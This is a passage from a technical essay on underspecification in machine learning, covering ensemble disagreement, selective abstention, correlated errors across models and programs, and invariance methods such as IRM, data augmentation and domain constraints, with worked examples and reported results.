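They also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, which preserved 83 percent of the improvement. The single model takes much less computation to run than the ensemble, and an assessor has only one network to examine. But it comes from a new training run with its own seed, so it needs its own tests.

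### Disagreement as a warning

Runs A and B give identical predictions whenever x1 equals x2, but their predictions differ by 0.8 at (1, 0). A system that compared the two predictions would therefore flag the kind of input for which the training data did not determine the prediction, without needing the correct answer.

Disagreement also puts a lower bound on error. By the bound in the theory section, two classifiers' average error is at least half their disagreement rate, which can be measured without labels. Pairs of ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 51 percent of ObjectNet images, so their average error was at least 25.5 percent. Disagreement gives no upper bound on error, because models that agree on every input could be wrong on all of them.

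Estimating accuracy from agreement requires a further assumption. The method of Baek and colleagues works where agreement and accuracy follow the same line, and they explicitly do not claim that this happens everywhere. Finer comparisons may help, since *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023) reports that comparing all the probabilities the models assign detects failures under shift more accurately than comparing only their top answers.

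It is less clear how much disagreement adds to the uncertainty that a single model already expresses. Abe and colleagues measure a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, and show that

ensemble uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement between them

Suppose one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Each has an uncertainty of 0.18, and their average, 0.5 and 0.5, has an uncertainty of 0.5. The difference, 0.32, comes from disagreement between the models. If both models gave 0.5 and 0.5, their average would also have an uncertainty of 0.5, but none of it would come from disagreement.

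Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But when Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same on both. For these image datasets, disagreement therefore added little to the members' own uncertainty as a sign that an image was shifted. The result may not carry over to shifts on which each model makes confident predictions using a different rule.

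Comparing the answers of an ensemble's members cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. McCoy and colleagues' 100 language models averaged 1 percent accuracy on passive sentences. With only two possible labels, two models at that accuracy can disagree on at most 2 percent of cases. Disagreement within an ensemble of these models would therefore have given almost no warning about sentences that they nearly always got wrong.

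Checking for contradictions can expose some errors that models share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of language models both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the check can't distinguish from both being right.

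### Abstaining when members conflict

An ensemble can also decline to answer. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) gives a rule for when to abstain, with a mathematical guarantee. Each member votes, and a statistical test calculates how likely a vote at least this lopsided would be if the top two answers were equally popular among all the pipeline's possible runs. If that probability is above a threshold α, the ensemble abstains.

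With α = 0.05, a ten-model ensemble gives an answer only if at least nine of the votes for its top two answers go to the same one. A 20-model ensemble needs 15. A five-model ensemble always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25 percent, probability of occurring by chance, which is above the threshold.

On any input, the ensemble is guaranteed to have at most a probability of α of giving a different answer from the one most runs of the pipeline would give. This guarantee also holds under distribution shift because it depends only on how the runs vote. If the runs are evenly split between two answers, an ensemble of ten abstains about 98 percent of the time. The ensemble can therefore detect some effects of underspecification while the system is in use, provided that the runs disagree.

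Black and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, mostly from finance and medicine. Among 24 single models trained with different seeds, at least two disagreed on 57 percent of cases in a small German credit dataset and on 4 to 10 percent in the others. Selective ensembles of ten or more never contradicted one another on a test case. Such contradictions should be rare, because two ensembles of ten can contradict each other only if one has at least nine votes for an answer and the other has at least nine against it. Even when training runs are evenly split between the two answers, that happens about once in 4,300 comparisons.

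The table shows how often the ensembles abstained and how many wrong answers remained. The last two columns are shares of all cases, calculated from the accuracies that Black and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Abstains, 10 members | Abstains, 20 members | Wrong answers, 20 members | Wrong answers, 20 members that never abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit risk | 29.1% | 16.5% | 17.1% | 25.3% |
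| Taiwanese credit default | 3.9% | 2.3% | 16.7% | 17.8% |
| Income | 4.3% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| Warfarin dose | 5.0% | 3.1% | 29.9% | 31.2% |
| Seizure detection | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.5% |

When predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the ensemble abstained on 3.1 percent of patients and still gave a wrong answer for 29.9 percent. Another ensemble would almost certainly have repeated those wrong answers. Black and colleagues acknowledge that a pipeline's most common answer can be wrong. Abstention usefully protects patients from recommendations that depend on the random seed, but it removed few of the errors here.

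Small ensembles that always return a prediction do not offer the same protection. Banerjee and colleagues point out that two small ensembles from the same pipeline can still give different predictions for cases near the decision boundary.

### How often members fail together

How much a majority vote helps depends on whether its models fail on the same cases. Suppose three models each fail 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, exactly two fail on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7 percent of cases and all three on 0.1 percent, so the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If they always fail together, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, the same as a single model. The vote can also do worse than a single model. If exactly two models fail whenever any of them does, the majority is wrong 15 percent of the time.

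Runs with different seeds are rarely independent in this sense, because some cases are harder than others. If a share p of runs gets a case wrong, two runs both get it wrong with probability p². Averaged over all cases, this equals the square of the mean error rate, which is what independence would give, plus the variance of p across cases. This is consistent with the near-independent errors that Jordan found, which concern one run on different images, whereas a vote depends on different runs on the same image.

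Shared errors can greatly limit what a vote achieves, as McCoy and colleagues' 100 models show. Their average error on the ordinary test was about 16 percent, and all 100 were wrong on 5.4 percent of the cases, so no vote could have brought the error below that. If their errors had been independent, a vote of all 100 would almost never have failed.

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and the majority output is used. The method assumes that independently written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests and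 then ran on a million more.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently, and eight failed together on two tests. Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

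Voting would still have reduced failures. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average program failed on about 702 of the million tests, while at least two of three randomly chosen programs failed together on about 37. That is a 19-fold improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about one. Since no more than eight programs ever failed together, a majority of all 27 would have been right on every test. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and they cautioned that their result came from one fairly small program. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded to attacks from supporters of N-version programming. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce the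 shared failures.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 neural networks that classify images, most of them with similar accuracy. Networks that differed only in their starting weights shared the most errors. Networks shared progressively fewer errors when they differed in settings, architecture, training objective and training data, in that order. Combining a standard ResNet-50 with a model trained on different data by a different method raised accuracy from about 76 to 83.4 percent. Changing only the seed is the easiest way to build an ensemble, but it leaves the most shared errors.

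Language models from different companies can still share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

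Lower correlation does not always mean many fewer joint errors. For two models with error rates p1 and p2 and an error correlation of ρ, Gorbett and colleagues use the formula

joint error = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

If both error rates are 10 percent, the joint error is 1 percent plus 9ρ percent. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces it only from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. They found that the correlation fell by this much when they paired models from different families instead of the same family and read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the activity and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. Choosing a more accurate second model can therefore reduce the joint error more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

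Pairwise correlations also do not determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, so no vote among these models could exceed 94.8 percent accuracy. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key could account for part of it.

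### Members trained to disagree

New seeds may all lead to similar solutions, so developers can instead train the members to differ. Lee and colleagues (2022) and Pagliardini and colleagues (2022) proposed methods that make models fit the same labelled data while disagreeing on unlabelled inputs from a different source. The penalty that Teney and colleagues used on the four-tile images also encouraged models to differ.

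In the two-feature example, fitting the training data requires w1 + w2 = 1, and the prediction at (1, 0) is w1. If predictions must stay between 0 and 1, two models that disagree as much as possible at (1, 0) have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). One of them is exactly right, but averaging them gives (0.5, 0.5) again. The benefit comes from choosing between them, which can be done with a single labelled example at (1, 0) or with prior knowledge that x2 is irrelevant.

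Without such knowledge, it is hard to pick the right answer even when one of the models gives it. When 15 language models answered questions about Colombian law, at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). But a majority vote scored only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer. Of the four automatic methods Chen tried for choosing a model for each question, the most successful captured about 9 percent of the possible gain over always using the best model, too little to distinguish from zero.

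Training for disagreement works only if the unlabelled inputs include cases where the competing rules give different answers. If x1 = x2 in every input, the rules always give the same answer. The method also cannot fix a structural failure. In the skin-lesion example, a model that ignores surgical ink fits the training data less well, so requiring a close fit to those data could exclude it.

### Run-to-run variance and shared error

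For predictions on a numerical scale, a simple formula separates the part of the error that an ensemble removes from the part that it leaves. Let y be the right answer for some input, m the average prediction over all the pipeline's possible runs, and σ² the variance between runs. If an ensemble averages K runs with independent seeds, its expected squared error is

(m − y)² + σ²/K

Suppose run A's and run B's weights are equally likely outcomes of training. At (1, 0), the right answer is 1, the average prediction is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so a single run has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Averaging four runs reduces this to 0.29 and averaging 16 reduces it to 0.26, but no number of runs can bring it below 0.25. As the ensemble grows, its prediction would vary less from one retraining to the next but would still be wrong by about 0.5.

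An ensemble of runs from one pipeline therefore reduces run-to-run variance but not the error that the runs share. Including models trained on different data or with different methods can also reduce some of the shared error, because those models may not make the same mistakes. Evidence from language models suggests that much of the shared error will still remain.

An assessor should not calculate an ensemble's reliability from its members' separate results. Suppose that each of three models passes 10,000 test cases without a failure, which supports an upper limit of 0.03 percent on its failure rate. If their failures were independent, the majority would fail on at most about 0.000027 percent of cases. An assessor would need about 11 million cases without a failure to support that figure by testing the ensemble itself. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification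 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. But an assessor can test a frozen ensemble as a whole. If its combined output passes 10,000 cases without a failure, the limit of 0.03 percent applies to the ensemble, however strongly its members' errors are correlated.

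## Narrowing the choice with invariances, augmentation and domain constraints

In the two-feature example, a developer who knows that x2 is irrelevant can require the model to ignore it, which works better than averaging runs A and B. This sets w2 to 0, and since the training data require w1 + w2 = 1, the only model left is (1, 0). Every seed then leads to the correct model, and the test error is still zero.

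*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* recommends this approach in general. The added requirement need not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test, because the near-optimal set already contains a model that behaves well. In a structural failure, however, such as the skin-lesion model's use of surgical ink, the requirement would lower the score. The clearest recent evidence that an added requirement makes runs agree comes from Feng and colleagues, whose runs used a stock phrase inconsistently until the training data included a rule for when to use it.

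A developer cannot use the ordinary test to check whether a requirement is the right one. If the developer wrongly believed that x1 was irrelevant, the resulting model would have weights (0, 1). It would also get a perfect test score, but its error at (1, 0) would be 1, slightly worse than run B's.

### Data augmentation

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples with their labels unchanged, which trains the model to ignore the alteration. In the two-feature example, a developer could copy the point (1, 1), change x2 to 0 and keep the label 1. Adding this copy to the training data determines the weights without any new measurements.

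*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as a way of removing features. For example, the more a developer varies the colours of the training images, the less a model can rely on colour. According to the paper, augmentation improves performance under distribution shift only if the developer happens to choose alterations that disrupt the misleading cues.

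In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan measured how augmentation affects the variation between runs on CIFAR-10. The augmentation flipped images at random, shifted them by up to two pixels and covered part of each one. Without it, average accuracy fell from 94.4 to about 87.5 percent. Less accurate networks tend to vary more, so Jordan compared these networks with equally accurate ones trained with augmentation on only 20 percent of the images. The networks trained without augmentation had 3.5 times the variance between runs, or about 1.9 times the standard deviation.

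Combining many networks raised accuracy to 91.2 percent without augmentation and to 89.8 percent with the reduced data. The larger gain without augmentation suggests that those networks disagreed more. Networks that disagree more on individual images also produce noisier scores, so some of the extra variance may be noise. Jordan does not know how augmentation reduces the variance. The comparison also used ordinary test images, so it does not show that augmentation makes runs more alike under distribution shift.

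The right alterations depend on the task. Teney and colleagues point out that rotating images may help a model identify flowers but not traffic signs, since an arrow that points left points right after half a turn. This mistake would probably lower the test score, but others would not. Suppose a model can recognise every stop sign in the data by either its shape or its colour. Training on grayscale images would not lower the test score, but the model might miss a sign when snow hides its outline.

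### Invariance across environments

Developers do not always know which features a model should ignore. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to find out from data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals or countries. In the paper's example, 80 percent of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pastures, compared with 90 percent in another's. A model should rely on shape rather than grass, because the link between cows and their shape is the same in both countries.

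Their method, usually called IRM, trains a model f to minimise

sum over environments of [error(f) + λ · slope(f)²]

Here the slope is how fast the error in that environment changes as all the model's outputs grow by the same small percentage. If the slope is not zero, the model could reduce its error in that environment by scaling its outputs up or down. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with two features, x1 and x2. The feature x1 has variance σ², and the answer y is x1 plus noise with the same variance. The feature x2 is y plus noise with variance 1, so it is a consequence of the answer. σ² is 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second. The best weights on x1 and x2 change from about (0.09, 0.91) in the first environment to (0.05, 0.95) in the second. If a model uses only x1, the best weight is 1 in both.

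| Weights | Error when σ² = 10 | Error when σ² = 20 | Squared slope in each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Ordinary training selects x2 because using it gives much smaller errors. With the penalty, the totals are 30 for (1, 0) and 2 + 8λ for (0, 1), so (1, 0) has the lower total whenever λ is above 3.5. If something later changes x2 without changing y, only (1, 0) still works.

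This is a structural failure, since the better model has the larger training error. IRM would not help with runs A and B, because every pair of weights that sums to 1 has zero error wherever x2 equals x1, and the slope of the error there is also zero. If the features differed in some examples from one environment, ordinary training on the combined data would already find (1, 0).

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest, but they flipped a quarter of the labels, so no model that used only the shape could exceed 75 percent accuracy. Colour agreed with the label on 80 and 90 percent of images in the two training environments and on 10 percent in the test environment. They trained ten models with each method.

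| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment | Standard deviation in test environment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% | 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% | 2.5 |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% | 0.4 |

Ordinary training failed by almost the same amount in every run, as expected of a structural failure. IRM greatly improved the average but made the results about four times as variable across runs. Removing colour gave a better average than IRM and the smallest spread, but it requires knowing that colour is the problem.

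*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives further, theoretical reasons to doubt IRM. It analyses data in which some features have a fixed relationship with the label and others have a relationship that varies between environments. Even with unlimited data, a linear model trained with IRM ignores the varying features only if there are more environments than varying features. If each hospital is an environment and ten features vary, a developer would need data from at least 11 hospitals. With fewer hospitals, some models that use only the varying features have a lower training error than the best model that ignores them.

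For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a model can nearly minimise the IRM objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal model on the training data, yet have almost zero accuracy when the varying relationships reverse. The penalised pipeline is therefore underspecified too, because its criteria barely distinguish this model from the ideal one. They do not prove that training would find such a model.

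The largest early comparison found no practical advantage either. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a benchmark called DomainBed, in which a model trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs and paintings, and is tested on another, such as sketches. They trained 45,900 networks, using nine methods on seven datasets. Ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy and IRM 66.0. The best method, CORAL, which makes the statistics of a network's internal features match across environments, averaged 67.2. The ordinary networks did well partly because they were large and were trained with a lot of augmentation.

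For these averages, the researchers chose each model's settings using validation data from the training environments. On the coloured digits, IRM scored 51.8 percent, about the same as ordinary training. When they chose the settings using data from the test environment instead, IRM scored 70.2 percent and ordinary training scored 58.5 percent. IRM can therefore help, but a developer may need labelled data from the new environment to choose its settings well.

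DomainBed gives only indirect evidence about variation between runs. It repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, and reported the standard error of each average. The standard error was larger for IRM than for ordinary training on four of the five datasets without digits, including DomainNet, where it was 1.9 points for IRM and 0.2 for ordinary training. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, and the differences in settings add to the spread, but these results don't suggest that IRM's penalty made runs more alike.

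Ordinary training has remained hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which a better-tuned version of it outperformed all recent leading methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) was motivated by the original finding to build a similar benchmark for models that combine several types of input. However, *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) improved ordinary training by an average of 2.4 percent on five benchmarks by adding a step that favours weights at which training on different environments would produce similar updates. The same step seems to have made IRM considerably worse.

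Rankings can also change when someone repeats the experiments. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations, CORAL scored 47.6 percent and ordinary training 46.1 in an earlier benchmark. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both methods and reported 41.6 percent for CORAL and 49.0 for ordinary training. The margins of error on these averages were between 0.8 and 1.8 points, so the seed alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. Differences in settings or software may have contributed.

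Most of this research treats variation between runs as a margin of error on an average rather than as something to reduce. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) compares methods on one dataset by average accuracy alone (85.5 percent for ordinary training and 83.5 percent for IRM). *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports confidence intervals but repeats each data split only three times. To learn whether an invariance penalty fixes underspecification, a developer would need to do many runs with and without it and compare how much the results vary on the same stress test.

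### Domain constraints

Knowledge of the subject can also rule out models. In the epidemic example, early case counts fix only the growth rate, at 0.25 a day, so R0 equals 1 + 0.25·D. Suppose clinical data show that D, the time patients stay infectious, is 8 to 12 days. R0 is then between 3 and 4, and the forecast peak between 30 and 40 percent of the population.

A law can hold exactly without determining the forecast. In the SIR model, people only move between three groups, so the total always equals N. Every forecast in the earlier table satisfies this conservation law, including the ones with peaks of 0.4 and 36 percent.

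Monotonicity, the requirement that raising an input never lowers the output, is a common constraint in credit and risk scoring. In the two-feature example, it requires both weights to be at least zero. This rules out the pair (5, −4) and limits the error at (1, 0) to 1, but runs A and B both satisfy the constraint. Similarly, the Catalan risk scores were all monotonic but still conflicted for many people.

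Developers can also remove an input they do not want the model to use. When D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney-injury model without the timestamp, it scored 0.368 on the main accuracy measure (the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for how rare kidney injury is), compared with 0.346 to 0.366 for the 15 models that had the timestamp. Removing it therefore did not lower the score on the ordinary test, as one would expect if the problem was underspecification.

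But removing the timestamp did not remove all information about the time of day. The researchers attached an extra output to the model, without letting it influence the rest of the network, and trained it to predict which quarter of the day a record came from. It was right 85 percent of the time, probably because staff order more blood tests at some hours than at others. The model may not use this information to predict kidney injury, but it could. D'Amour and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they don't report the model's results on the altered records or the spread across seeds. The experiment therefore shows that removing the timestamp did not hurt performance, but not that it made the model less dependent on the time of day.

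### Searching for distinct models and then choosing

A developer who cannot state the requirement in advance may still recognise the right model among several candidates. Ordinary retraining often produces candidates that are too similar, as it did with the four-tile images. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues train several models together and add two penalties:

total loss = prediction loss + λ1 · similarity of the models + λ2 · sensitivity to unnatural changes

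The similarity penalty uses each model's input gradient, which lists how much the output changes when each input value changes slightly. For each pair of models, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the two-feature example, the gradient is the pair of weights. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but so are (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3), which also fit the training data perfectly. Perpendicular gradients therefore don't guarantee that any of the models is right.

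The second penalty stops models from reducing the first in useless ways. An image has so many pixels that two models can have perpendicular gradients by depending on different isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore learn from unlabelled images what natural variation looks like and penalise sensitivity to anything else. Those images must include the kinds of input the model will receive in use. If x2 equalled x1 in all of them, the only natural change would be to raise or lower both features together, and two models that responded only to that change could never have perpendicular gradients.

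The table shows the results on the four-tile images. Each number is the average over four tests, one for each tile, using whichever model did best on that test.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.5% |
| Similarity penalty only, 8 models | 63.0% |
| Similarity penalty only, 1,024 models | 71.9% |
| Both penalties, 8 models | 76.2% |
| Both penalties, then further training without the similarity penalty | 84.8% |
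| The same, then combining features from the best models | 85.4% |
| Training directly on data like the test data | 85.5% |

The last two rows are almost equal, so the search found nearly everything there was to find. But the unlabelled images included the test images, and the best model for each test was chosen using the correct answers.

On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, Teney and colleagues kept a trained network fixed and retrained only its last layer. Accuracy at the new hospital was 68.4 percent with ordinary training and 82.5 percent for the best model after the full procedure. The similarity penalty increased the variation between models in both directions, so some were worse than the ordinary one. The search is meant to produce this variation, but the variation makes the choice of model critical. The models that did best at one new hospital were typically not the best at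 another.

Choosing a model may not take much data. Accuracy on 1 percent of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the full set. A clinic that could label that many local images could pick a good model with confidence, but it would also need fresh images to measure that model's accuracy. Copying a good run's internal representation into another model, as Yang and Park did in 2026, likewise requires identifying a good run first.

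In the same comparison, results on this task still varied considerably with the invariance methods. CORAL scored 77.9 percent with a margin of 6.6 points. DANN, which trains a network to make an image's environment hard to predict from its features, scored 68.4 percent with a margin of 9.2 points.

### When a constraint is better evidence than a test

A constraint usually covers only one aspect of a model's behaviour. A model that ignores colour may still fail on blurred images, and the low correlations between stress tests suggest that fixing one weakness will often leave the others unchanged. Some requirements are also hard to write down. A bank can easily require that a higher income never lower a credit score, because income is a single number in its records, but there is no such formula for recognising an animal by its shape. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, the causes that matter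 in a photograph are objects in the world, while the model receives only hundreds of thousands of correlated pixels.

Augmentation and penalties encourage a property but don't guarantee it. Arjovsky and colleagues found that their own IRM models were not perfectly invariant, so an assessor would still have to test a frozen model trained this way. Building the property into the model's structure can provide the guarantee. If a system first converts every photograph to grayscale, two photographs that differ only in ways the conversion removes must receive the same answer. A classifier that averages its outputs for an image and its mirror image gives both the same result, apart from rounding.

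Such a guarantee is stronger than a test result. If an assessor recoloured 10,000 photographs and a frozen model never changed its answer, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate of changed answers would be 0.03 percent. That limit would apply only to photographs like those tested, and only until the next retraining. The guarantee from the grayscale step covers every photograph, including those from a new camera, and every seed. The assessor only has to confirm that the deployed software includes the step and that nothing bypasses it.

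The guarantee does not cover accuracy. A model that gives every photograph the same answer is also invariant to colour, so the assessor still has to measure accuracy on the frozen model.
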